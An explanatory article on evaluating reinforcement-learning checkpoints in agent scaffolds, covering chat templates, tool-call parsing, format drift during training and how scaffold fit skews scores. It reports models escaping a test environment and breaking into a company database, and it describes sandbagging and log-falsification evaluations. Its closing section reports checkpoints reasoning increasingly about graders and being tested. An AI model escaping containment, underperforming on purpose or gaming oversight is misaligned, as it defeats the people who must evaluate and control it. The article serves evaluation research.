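# Testing reinforcement-learning checkpoints in production agent scaffolds

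## Background: checkpoints, scaffolds and elicitation

Developers train a large language model over weeks or months and periodically save a copy of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, or a "snapshot" in Anthropic's terminology. Engineers keep checkpoints partly so that they can go back if a run crashes or goes wrong. A checkpoint from late in training already answers questions and follows instructions, and it may be able to operate a computer through an agent scaffold, the software that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Developers and outside evaluators can therefore test it for skills, including dangerous ones, before training ends. However, the best available scaffolds were built around other, finished models.

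### One model from raw text to reinforcement learning

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its makers released the intermediate checkpoints, data and code. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they trained the 32-billion-parameter version. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text. A shorter stage, midtraining, added 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. A third stage extended the context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once, from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. The three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors.

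A checkpoint is a saved set of model weights, so several checkpoints can be averaged. At the end of that third stage, the team averaged the last three, from steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921, and used the result as the final base model.

Post-training came next and took about nine days. The team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on examples of the responses developers want. It then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response. The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL). In each RL step, roughly, the model makes several attempts at each task in a batch, a checker scores them, and the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics or code, the checker can be a program that compares answers or runs tests. The first RL run for the 32B model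 lasted about five days. After the release, the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 processors, and the resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, performed better.

Two checkpoints from the same RL run have the same architecture and token vocabulary but different weights, so they assign different probabilities to possible outputs. An RL update cannot target skill alone, because it also strengthens whatever layout, phrasing or length happened to accompany the rewarded attempts.

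The order of the stages is only a convention. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside language models, lists three open base models whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage, and the order differs among them. OLMo 2 follows SFT with DPO and then RL. Apertus 1.5 puts RL before DPO and adds a further alignment stage at the end. One branch of Olmo 3, RL-Zero, applies RL to the base model without SFT. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent release of checkpoints from every major stage of a 16-billion-parameter model. Anyone can study the stages of these models one at a time, whereas outsiders studying Claude or GPT depend on what the companies choose to report.

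Not every checkpoint leads to the released model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on the Evon model family, says that the developers discarded one stretch of fine-tuning because of a data-splitting error, then rebuilt the curriculum. They later restarted from the checkpoint at iteration 2,000, after a measure of the model's internal load balance had worsened in subsequent checkpoints. A low score may therefore come from a checkpoint on a branch that the developers are about to abandon.

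### Why a pretraining checkpoint cannot act as an agent

A pretraining checkpoint continues text. Given the line "Find out why the login test fails and fix it," it might plausibly write the next ticket in the same bug tracker, or a colleague's reply asking which login test, instead of opening a file to investigate. Both continuations are good predictions of what follows such a line on the web.

According to the Evon report, continued pretraining left the base model fluent in its target languages, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then taught it the "chat protocol": following a request, producing a final answer, calling tools and keeping up a conversation. The protocol is written in a chat template, the fixed markup that separates system, user, assistant and tool messages in the text a model reads and writes. A model that has not been trained on this markup has no learned tendency to end its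 message where the assistant's turn should end, or to put a command where software will look for one. METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, therefore asks evaluators in its elicitation guidelines (2024) to do at least basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and "general agency" before they measure anything.

If a model goes through SFT before RL, its checkpoints have these habits from the first RL step. In principle, a developer can load one of them in place of the finished model and the agent software will run.

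The Instruct, Think and RL-Zero checkpoints of Olmo 3 share a base model and all had RL, but they would be run in the same agent scaffold after quite different preparation. For the Instruct branch, Ettinger and colleagues made SFT data specifically for function calling (tool use). They describe the Think branch's SFT data as covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation. RL-Zero had neither kind of SFT data, although the midtraining mix shared by all the branches already contained some instructions and worked reasoning.

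### The parts of a scaffold

An agent scaffold, often called a harness, is the software that prompts the model, runs its tool calls, returns the results and manages its context. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness by what it controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when execution may stop. The model contributes only text, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, explains: without tools, Claude can only respond with text.

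OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows the parts at work, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account from inside the company, goes through them in order. Say a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex first assembles a prompt, which contains:

- the instructions, or system prompt, which OpenAI writes for particular models and ships with the program;
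- a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts, among them a shell for running commands, a planning tool and web search;
- notes on permissions, the current folder and the user's shell;
- the user's request.

If the model replies with a tool call, such as a command to print the README file, Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for one request. If the model replies with an ordinary message, Codex treats the work as complete and returns control to the user. Under this stopping rule, a half-trained model that writes "I will now run the tests" without calling a tool ends the task, even if it might have run the tests next.

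Because the prompt grows with every call, a scaffold also has to manage the context. When the conversation passes a set number of tokens, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that stands in for the whole. Claude Code does something similar, and Anthropic warns its users that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear in the summary. (The same documentation uses "checkpoint" for a saved state of the user's files, which has nothing to do with model weights.)

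How much of this an agent needs is an open question. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that they vary enormously in size. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is a minimal scaffold, meaning one with a short prompt and very few tools. It consists of about 100 lines of Python with one tool (the bash command line), a message history that only grows, and limits on cost and number of steps. Claude Code and Codex are production scaffolds, which companies build for users of released models. Claude Code has 43 tools, loads some of their definitions only when needed, and can start further agents for subtasks. Codex screens actions against policy rules, uses a language model to review requests for approval, and sandboxes execution on three operating systems.

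These additions help a finished model, but each one is also another convention that a checkpoint has to get right. A scaffold's tool schema is the set of names, arguments and syntax it accepts. A call is valid if the scaffold can parse it and match it to that schema, whether or not the call helps with the task. In mini-SWE-agent, the model has to produce a bash command in the expected place, while in Claude Code it has to choose among dozens of tool names and fill in the right fields for each.

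Barbaste and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent's reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because the developers reported their own figures, for different models at different dates. It does show that a 100-line scaffold can be enough for a capable model, but not whether a particular checkpoint would score the same in a small scaffold as in a large one.

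An agent scaffold wraps a model to make an agent. An evaluation harness is separate software that runs the agent on a set of test tasks and scores it.

### Reasons to test before training ends

The simplest reason to test intermediate checkpoints is that agentic skill can change unevenly during RL. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it tested snapshots from various points in training as well as the final release candidates. Some snapshots did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, others on tests of cyberattack or autonomy. Anthropic took the cautious course of including every snapshot's scores in the report it used to choose safeguards. Some of this variation may be chance, since agent scores vary from run to run, and some may come from how well each snapshot suited the test software. Even so,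 a developer that tested only the last checkpoint could miss the highest score in some domain.

Testing the final checkpoint delays the release for as long as the test lasts, while evaluators can test earlier checkpoints during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) claims this advantage for outside review of the whole training run.

The most pressing reason to test checkpoints before release is that companies use models internally long before the public sees them. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed within a week of each other. In one, an unreleased model bypassed the company's restrictions and posted benchmark results publicly on GitHub after OpenAI had told it to keep them private. In the other, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a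 more capable pre-release model, both without their guardrails, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A test at release would have come too late in both cases. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a capability test, so testing carries risk too. Giving an unreleased model tools to measure its capabilities is a form of internal use and needs containment like any other.

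California's SB 53 also gives frontier developers some reason to test models early, because it requires them to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. As the publication Transformer points out, the law sets no minimum standard for how well they do this.

### Elicitation, and two explanations for a low score

A typist who learned on a French keyboard types 70 words a minute on it, but only 25 when an employer tests her on an American keyboard, where several letters are in different places. Elicitation means getting someone or something to show the best performance it is capable of, which here would mean giving her a French keyboard or a day to practise. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score with good elicitation, in her case 45 words a minute. A second candidate who has barely learned to type might also score 25 on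 the American keyboard, so the employer could not tell the two apart from that score.

Evaluators of language models care about the better score because the person who eventually uses a model may be more skilful than the person who tested it. METR warns that a thief or an employee might fine-tune the model, and that users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools. It also warns that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in the evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability. METR therefore aims to measure the capability that "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement" could reach, because it considers the model exactly as it stands too low a mark. Evaluators commonly test a helpful-only model, a version without harmlessness training, so that refusals do not hide capability. Anthropic tested helpful-only snapshots of both Claude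 models alongside the ordinary ones.

METR also sorts the remaining failures into three categories. A failure is "spurious" if it has little to do with underlying ability and could be removed across nearly all tasks by a small amount of training data, a scaffold change or a bug fix. Examples include refusals, broken formatting and prompts that misdescribe the tools. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or fails to use information from earlier in its context. "Tradeoffs" fall between the two, because a correction that helps on some tasks would hurt on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators should fix spurious failures, even on the final test, and leave real ones alone. METR describes these categories as informed guesses that it had not tested by experiment.

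The scheme is harder to apply to a checkpoint in the middle of RL than to a finished model. For example, a checkpoint might send a malformed edit command on its first attempt to change a file, repeat it five times and run out of steps. The formatting error looks spurious, but the run ended before the checkpoint had to find the bug, so it is unclear whether it could have. METR allows evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure as a success, but here that would credit the checkpoint with a skill it hasn't shown. Counting the run as a failure would assume, with no more evidence, that the checkpoint lacks the skill.

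A checkpoint may score low in a production scaffold because it lacks the skill being tested or because it fits the scaffold poorly. The cause affects what the developer should do. If the skill is missing, the safeguards for it can wait until a later checkpoint. If the fit is poor, the skill may already be in the weights, and anyone inside the company could elicit it by running the same checkpoint in a simpler scaffold.

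## How a scaffold turns model output into actions

A missing marker or a misnamed argument can be enough to make a checkpoint fit a scaffold poorly. One turn of an agent, from the prompt to the tool's result, shows how this lowers a score.

### One turn, step by step

OpenAI's guide to harmony, the chat template for its open-weight gpt-oss models, documents the template's individual markers. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco.

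The software first turns the conversation into one string. In the harmony format, one marker opens each message, a second separates the header from the content and a third closes the message. The header gives the role, which is system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The example string starts with a system message that sets the date, the reasoning effort and the "channels" the model may write in. A developer message then lists the available functions, including `get_current_weather`, and the arguments each one takes. The user's question comes next, and the string ends with the opening of an assistant message, which the model continues.

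A released model comes with the template its developers trained it on, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly with any other. Someone who loads a training checkpoint has to find out which markup it had been trained on by then. If they guess wrong, the prompt will be unlike any the model was trained on.

In the example, the model first writes "Need to use function get_current_weather." in the "analysis" channel, which holds its reasoning. It then opens a message in the "commentary" channel, addresses it to `functions.get_current_weather`, labels the content as JSON and writes `{"location":"San Francisco"}`. It ends the message with a marker that means "call this tool".

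That last marker is a stop token, so the server stops generating when the model produces it. Harmony has one stop token for tool calls and another for finished responses. A fully trained model normally produces these tokens, but a checkpoint that leaves one out may keep writing until it hits a length limit. Since a tool result is the most likely text after a tool call, the checkpoint may also make up the weather data and base its answer on it.

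Similar failures occur with released models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, collected 32,373 issues users had filed about Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. They read 3,037 of them by hand and found 255 bugs that appeared only when the model responded in a particular way. In one, a CrewAI agent returned what looked like web search results although the search tool had never run. The cause may not have been a missing stop token, but again the scaffold could not detect the problem from the text.

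#### The parser

After generation stops, a parser matches patterns in the text to separate the reasoning, tool calls and answer. The *harmony tool parser* in vllm-mlx, an open-source program for serving models, accepts a tool call that ends with any of five markers or at the end of the text. Its pattern for a final answer matches only if the text contains the marker for a finished response. A separate parser handles the analysis channel.

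If a checkpoint writes the right command in the wrong wrapper, such as an ordinary code block, the parser finds no call. The scaffold's stop rule determines what happens next. Codex, as described earlier, ends the task there, and so does a hacking-exercise agent that the security company Dreadnode documents. Chen and colleagues describe a Codex run in which the model wrote that it was continuing and would report back when the work was complete, but the turn had already ended and the work had stopped.

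Other scaffolds fail more visibly. One LangChain user's program crashed because the model replied conversationally, without the thought and action markers that the parser needed. Output that did not match the parser's template caused 49 of the 255 bugs. Of these, 39 were in LangChain and CrewAI, whose users combine a parser with a model of their choice, and ten were in Codex and Gemini-CLI. A possible reason, according to Chen and colleagues, is that OpenAI and Google develop those two scaffolds and their own models around similar formats. A checkpoint in a production scaffold may be closer to the LangChain case, because its output format can still change during RL.

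A checkpoint can also put text in the wrong channel. If it writes its reasoning where the final answer belongs, the scaffold presents the reasoning as the answer and ends the run. If it puts the answer in the reasoning channel, the scaffold may receive an empty response. Empty responses from all causes accounted for 12 of the bugs. Gemini-CLI at first handled an empty response by dropping the user's latest prompt and continuing. After a fix, it retried the request and eventually showed an error.

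#### The schema check and the tool

When the parser finds a call, the scaffold compares it with the tool schema. A finished model usually gets the tool's name and arguments right, but a checkpoint may not have learned the convention yet, or may have learned a different one. Of the bugs that Chen and colleagues studied, 11 were caused by wrong names and 62 by argument values that the scaffold could not handle.

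Scaffolds handled bad arguments very differently. LangChain crashed in 11 of its 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model so it could try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. CrewAI displayed a raw programming error in 5 of its 7 cases. The same checkpoint could therefore fail an entire run in one scaffold but waste only one turn in another.

A call can pass the schema check and still fail when the tool runs. Gemini-CLI's edit tool replaces one exact string in a file with another. In one report, the model supplied a string that was not in the file, and the tool returned a no-match error. The model reread the file and repeated the mistake until it reached the step limit or the user gave up. All of those calls were valid under the definition given earlier. A finished model normally copies the old lines exactly, but a checkpoint that paraphrases them or drops some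 indentation will have its edits rejected even if the intended fix is right.

#### The result goes back into the context

In the weather example, the scaffold appends a message from the tool containing `{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}` and starts a new assistant message. OpenAI tells developers to keep the reasoning that led to a tool call in the prompt for the next turn, and to drop it once the model has given a final answer. If a scaffold drops it too early, the model has to work out again why it made the call.

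One large tool result can overflow the context window. In one CrewAI case, a user asked for a single database record and the agent fetched ten thousand, so the next request to the model was too long and the agent crashed. A checkpoint reaches the limit sooner if it reasons at length, or prints whole files where a finished model would search for a line. Automatic summaries prevent the crash, but Codex once summarized a long session and left out the edits it had already made, and the agent made a new plan as if it had just started.

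### How small error rates compound

Suppose a task needs 50 valid calls, a share *v* of the model's calls is valid, and, for now, each call succeeds or fails independently of the others. If a single bad call ends the run, as when the scaffold treats an unparsed call as a final message, the chance of making all 50 calls is *v*^50.

A scaffold can instead return an error after each bad call and end the run only after three in a row. Each required call then ends the run with probability (1 − *v*)^3, so the chance of completing all 50 required calls is (1 − (1 − *v*)^3)^50. Retries use extra turns, because one valid call takes 1/*v* attempts on average.

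| Share of valid calls | Runs that survive if one bad call ends them | Runs that survive if three in a row end them | Turns for 50 valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 78% | over 99.9% | about 50 |
| 0.98 | 36% | over 99.9% | about 51 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 95% | about 56 |
| 0.80 | 0.001% | 67% | about 62 |

Suppose two checkpoints can each solve half of the tasks if nothing interrupts them, but one makes valid calls 99.5% of the time and the other 98%. They would score about 39% and 18% in the strict scaffold, and about 50% each in the forgiving one. A developer who saw only the strict scores might conclude that the first checkpoint was twice as capable. To lose no more than 5% of runs under the strict rule, a model needs to make valid calls about 99.9% of the time.

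Under the forgiving rule, a checkpoint with 90% valid calls loses few runs but uses six more turns than it needs. The extra turns do no harm with a step limit of 200, but they make runs fail with a limit of 50.

### Why bad calls cluster

Real errors are not independent. At the next turn, the model reads its failed call along with the instructions and tool list that led to it, so it may well write the same call again. Misunderstanding a tool's schema also affects every call to that tool.

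In *AgentLens* (2026), a study that reviews the transcripts of coding agents, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored only 0.24 on tool calling. In 17 of 21 reviews, the model had wrapped its arguments in an extra layer of JSON, a mistake it made across many tools. The error messages listed the missing fields, yet in 15 reviews the model sent nearly the same malformed call again, sometimes with more nesting. In 20 of the 21 reviews, some calls worked once the model sent flat JSON. *AgentLens* attributes the problem to a bug in the tool parser at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, rather than to a gap in capability.

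Larger samples show clustering too. *StateMirror* (2026) counted hallucinated tool calls, which rest on false assumptions about the environment, in 4,398 runs of coding agents. They occurred in 43.9% of the runs. Affected runs averaged 5.3 of them if they failed and 3.1 if they succeeded, which works out to about 2.2 per run overall. If the errors fell on runs at random, only about one run in nine would have none, but 56% had none. Some runs are longer or harder than others, which must explain part of the difference. These errors also concern the state of the files more than format, so they are an imperfect guide to a checkpoint's parser failures.

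Clustering of bad calls has opposite effects on survival under the two stop rules. Suppose that 10% of calls are still bad overall, but half of bad calls are followed by another. Only about 5.6% of good calls can then be followed by a bad one. Under the strict rule, survival rises from 0.5% to about 6%, because the errors are grouped into fewer runs. Under the three-in-a-row rule, it drops from 95% to about 50%. Retries therefore protect a checkpoint much less than the table suggests if it tends to repeat its mistakes, and an evaluator cannot detect this tendency from the average share of valid calls.

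Some models recover after a format error. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), a study of models that act in simulated physical environments, sorts format errors into missing calls, calls that do not parse, and calls that parse but violate the schema. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, made format errors in 1,351 runs and returned to a valid format in every one. An evaluator can measure a checkpoint's recovery by comparing its rate of bad calls after a good call with its rate after a bad one.

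### Separating model faults from scaffold faults

The simplest way to find which component caused a failure is to change one component and see whether the failure still occurs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this differential testing, and advises checking the scorer and the test environment first, because faults there can look like model faults.

The relative effects of the model and the scaffold depend on which ones are compared. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) ran twelve models in one scaffold and found pass rates from 4.3% to 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 percentage points. Changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed moved the pass rate by only 4.9 to 7.2 points. But the twelve models ranged from weak to very strong, and checkpoints from one RL run are much closer to each other.

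*ProbeAgent* (2026) searched for situations in which agents fail, then counted how many failure modes two configurations had in common. Three GPT-5.6 models in the same scaffold shared 0.67 failure modes per pair, while Sonnet 5 in four different scaffolds shared 0.19. Sonnet 5 also ran out of time in 46% of its attempts in one scaffold and 12–13% in the others. This suggests that changing the scaffold can affect how an agent fails more than replacing its model with another from the same family. The counts are very small, though, with the three pairs of models sharing one, two and zero failure modes.

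#### Crossing models with scaffolds

In *When Agents Fail: Model or Harness—Who's to Blame?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested each of four models in each of four scaffolds. They collected 52,168 runs across six benchmarks, with four attempts at each task and some additional reference systems. Their main diagnostic is the valid completion rate, the share of runs that end normally and produce output the scorer can evaluate, whether or not it is correct. A run that crashes, times out or submits no patch does not count as a valid completion.

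On 45 of the harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified, this rate depended heavily on the pairing:

| Valid completion rate | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 99.4% | 99.4% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 47.8% | 95.0% | 87.2% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 25.6% | 95.0% | 96.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 80.6% | 88.9% | 92.2% | 98.3% |

Kimi's 39.4% in Codex comes from a poor fit between the model and the scaffold, since Kimi does much better in Pi and OpenCode, and Codex works almost perfectly with Qwen. To measure the misfit, Zhang and colleagues first predict the rate from averages. They add Kimi's average over all scaffolds (64.0%) to Codex's average over all models (76.9%) and subtract the overall average (81.8%), which gives 59.1%. The actual rate is almost 20 points lower, and this difference is called the interaction residual. For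 Kimi in Pi, the actual rate is about 21 points higher than predicted.

Kimi's final scores reflect the misfit. Kimi solved 48.9% of attempts in OpenCode but 10.6% in Codex, so an evaluator using only Codex would have measured about a fifth of the success rate it reached in OpenCode. Lost runs explain only part of this gap, because even among the runs that ended properly, Kimi solved at most 27% in Codex and at least 46% in OpenCode. DeepSeek, by contrast, finished nearly every run in every scaffold but never solved more than 36% of attempts, which points much more to the difficulty of the tasks than to the scaffold.

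A scaffold can still be responsible for a low score when nearly every run finishes normally. On ClawMark, a benchmark of simulated office work, Kimi finished 100% of its runs normally in Codex and 99% in Pi, but scored only about 12 out of 100 in each, compared with 70 in OpenCode. Its runs used about 56,000 tokens on average in Pi and 3.2 million in OpenCode, so it seems to have stopped almost immediately in Pi.

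Zhang and colleagues searched the logs for responses in which Kimi's reasoning announced an action but the output contained neither a tool call nor any visible text. These appeared in 40.5% of the runs in Pi, 6.75% in Codex, and none in the other two scaffolds. This looks like the missing-call failure described above, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because within Pi and within Codex the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones.

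A crossed comparison can identify a bad pairing but not the part responsible, because each scaffold bundles its prompt, tools, error handling and context management. The residual also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested only released models, so it is unknown how much further a half-trained model would depart from the averages.

#### Reading transcripts and replaying calls

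Evaluators usually read the transcripts to find the part responsible for a failure. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) automates this with a diagnosis agent that picks out the steps leading to the failure, writes down a root cause and links it to a layer of the scaffold. A single failure can be an accident, so the method merges diagnoses from many runs before anyone changes the scaffold.

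Transcripts record the call that the model wrote and the result that came back, but not what the program in between received. To examine this, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, took 47,828 shell commands that Claude Code and Codex had issued on Windows machines at one company. They sent the commands down the same route again, with a harmless program at the end that only reported what arrived. A command containing `console.log("test")`, for instance, could arrive as `console.log(test)`, which refers to a variable instead of a string.

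Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the commands that were at risk because they carried code, escape sequences or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. Judges who read only the transcripts blamed the model for 95.1% of the failures, although the route from the model to the shell had caused more than half of them. The data come from only six developers, all on Windows, where quoting rules are awkward, so the share of altered commands could be quite different on Linux test machines.

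Yang and colleagues' method would also work for a checkpoint. They first give the model's text to the interpreter that was supposed to receive it. The model made the error if the text does not parse, and the scaffold made it if the text parses but was changed on the way to the interpreter. To confirm a scaffold error, they repair only the part that changed the text and replay the run. The test can show that a checkpoint wrote a malformed command, but not whether a few training examples would be enough to stop it from doing so.

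## Output formats that shift during reinforcement learning

A model can write well-formed tool calls at the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and malformed ones a few hundred RL steps later. SFT trains on every token of the example responses, including closing tags and layout, so each wrong token adds to the loss. RL usually scores only the outcome of an attempt, such as whether the tests pass, so anything that does not affect the outcome can change without lowering the reward.

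### How the reward reinforces details it does not check

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes coding-agent training in which the model makes a group of attempts at each task. An attempt earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and applies the difference, called the advantage, to every token the model wrote in that attempt. Tokens in successful attempts become more likely, and tokens in failed attempts become less likely.

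Suppose four of eight attempts pass, so each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. Suppose also that the model left out a closing tag in four of the eight and the parser repaired it each time. If two of those four passed and two failed, their advantages cancel. If three happened to pass and one failed, their advantages add up to +1, and the model becomes a little more likely to leave out the tag next time, although the missing tag had nothing to do with the success. Chance can also push the other way, but the reward does not correct the format once it has shifted.

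If the training software uses a strict parser that ends every malformed attempt with a reward of 0, only one of the eight attempts passes and the average reward falls to 0.125. Each malformed attempt then has an advantage of −0.125, and the total advantage for the missing tag is −0.5 instead of +1.

The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, without SFT, and rewarded it for answering correctly and for putting tags around its reasoning and answer. The model became good at mathematics and code, but its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read, and DeepSeek had not rewarded readability or the use of a single language. For R1, its successor, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable examples and later added a reward for staying in one language.

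### Parsers that repair mistakes

Current training software often accepts formatting errors. Liu and colleagues wrote 13 malformed turns for Qwen3.5, a family of open models, each with one flaw, such as an unclosed tool call or a repeated argument. They ran the turns through the coding examples of four public RL frameworks. Prime-RL executed a call for 8 of the 13, slime and miles for 10 each, and SkyRL for 7 of the 10 that applied to it. None of the four penalized the flaw, because the reward came only from the final tests.

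Some repairs changed what a tool call did. When a turn contained the same argument twice, every public parser for Qwen's call format kept the second value, so the call deleted a folder instead of listing its contents, as it would have with the first value.

Parsers also differ in whether they detect tool calls that the model writes inside its reasoning block. The parser in vLLM, a common program for serving models, finds and runs these calls, while the parser in SGLang, a rival program, does not. A checkpoint that writes calls there might therefore work normally on vLLM but appear to stop without acting on SGLang, even with the same weights and scaffold.

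To test whether leniency harms training, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model repeatedly on 160 tasks it could already solve at least some of the time. A model trained with a stable recipe should end up solving nearly all of them.

- With Prime-RL's public recipe, the model received a hint after a malformed turn and continued. Reward climbed to roughly 70% and had collapsed by epoch 11, an epoch being one pass through the tasks.
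- When the software gave zero reward for invalid calls and unfinished attempts, reward rose to a plateau of 74.5%. It began to collapse at epoch 42, with format problems. This version checked the call only after the parser had cleaned it up, and 6 of the 13 malformed turns still got through.
- When the software also checked the raw text before parsing, all 13 failed, and reward held at around 80% without collapsing.

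Most of these comparisons rest on a single run each. The model passed 95% only after the team fixed numerical mismatches between the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them, so format was not the only source of instability. Still, the second run matters for checkpoint testing because it shows that parsed calls can look clean for dozens of epochs while the underlying text gets worse.

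### Format errors over the course of training

Early gains in reward can come largely from learning the answer format. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can train other models, every submitted checkpoint goes through the same five-hour RL stage. That stage allowed 88 to 273 updates at a low learning rate and mostly taught the answer format. The base model's average reward rose from 0.002 over its first ten steps to 0.131 over its last ten. Checkpoints that already answered in the expected format, including the best three, showed flat or falling reward. A rising score over the first few hundred steps is weak evidence that a model is becoming more skilled.

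Errors can also return late in training. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) trained a vision-language model to act in an environment by writing code, and tested it on 100 held-out situations after each round of RL. In each round from 11 to 20, fewer than five of the 100 episodes ended in a runtime error, meaning the code parsed but crashed. From round 21 to round 33, these errors made up most of the failures. Overall success kept rising until round 26, so the developers noticed the problem only because they logged each type of failure separately. A single success rate could also hide a rise in parser failures.

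A model can follow the required format in training and still fail to follow it in testing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports experiments that trained models to state how sure they were of their answers. For one small Qwen model, invalid outputs fell from under 3% after SFT to under 1% after RL. In another experiment, on mathematics problems, three of the reward schemes produced invalid outputs more than half the time, although the model had followed the format at least 90% of the time at the end of training. The paper's suspected explanation is that the outputs were too long and the software cut them off.

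### Reasoning that does not finish

Truncation is easy to mistake for missing skill because models write their reasoning before the answer, and a response that reaches the token limit usually contains no answer. *Singularity-Bench* found that some of its weakest checkpoints had learned to imitate long reasoning without learning to end it. RL on outcomes doesn't reward a model for being brief as long as it finishes within the training limit. If a production scaffold sets a lower limit, a checkpoint that routinely uses most of the training limit will be cut off before giving some answers it would have completed in training.

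Agents also have to signal that they have finished the whole task. Liu and colleagues' training scaffold requires the model to print one exact line to submit its work, and a line that is slightly wrong earns no reward. Their evaluation scaffold runs the tests whether or not the model submits, so it doesn't reveal this kind of error. In SkyRL's public recipe, the share of attempts that the model submitted fell from 96% to 61% at update 29, and reward dropped to 36.2%. Both the drop and the recovery took only a few updates. An evaluator who tested the checkpoint from update 29 in a scaffold that required submission would have greatly underestimated the model.

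### Other languages

According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts written entirely in English. In one example, the user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 AM while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activations in five such cases and found that it had represented the other language long before it switched. In the vodka example, it seems to have guessed the user's native language from the first few words.

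A switch like this wouldn't stop a parser from finding a tool call if the tags and argument names stayed the same. It could still lower the score if the scorer compares the answer with an English string, and it would make the transcript harder for a reviewer to check.

### The exp-rl-cap checkpoints

The most detailed public account of how a frontier model's reasoning changed during RL is OpenAI's March 2026 post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. It covers a series of checkpoints called exp-rl-cap, from a stretch of RL on capabilities that was part of the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These checkpoints had not yet had any safety training. The post also compares the last of them, exp-rl-cap-late, with the publicly released o3.

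OpenAI ran the checkpoints on a set of alignment evaluations and looked most closely at five. Log Falsification tests whether the model will falsify a log when the values it is recording exceed a required threshold. Impossible Coding Task tests whether the model claims to have finished a job that cannot be done. In Powerseeking Survey Falsification, the model gives private answers to a survey and then a copy for a safety board, and the evaluation checks whether the two match. In Sandbagging QA, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will block its deployment. Prisoner's Dilemma is a repeated game in which the model can deceive its opponent.

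Over the series, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on alignment environments. This share stayed at zero on capability evaluations. A broader category, which OpenAI calls metagaming, rose on both kinds of evaluation. It covers any reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that the scenario does not mention.

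In Log Falsification, the share of samples with metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, which suggests the increase was not simply due to the model writing more. OpenAI also found that the model had not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly, although it brought the subject up more often.

Early checkpoints rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later ones used them more often, and increasingly to mean a grader or overseer outside the scenario. The reasoning also became ungrammatical in places, as in "They can inspect vantage of conversation". OpenAI's researchers looked for odd words by comparing word frequencies with those in ordinary web text, but spotting these terms took extensive manual review because they are normal English words used with new meanings.

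A reward for outcomes does not constrain the vocabulary of the reasoning, which explains some of this. It explains the metagaming itself less well, since OpenAI suspects that metagaming helps earn reward. If so, RL would select for it, and continued training would strengthen it rather than change it at random.

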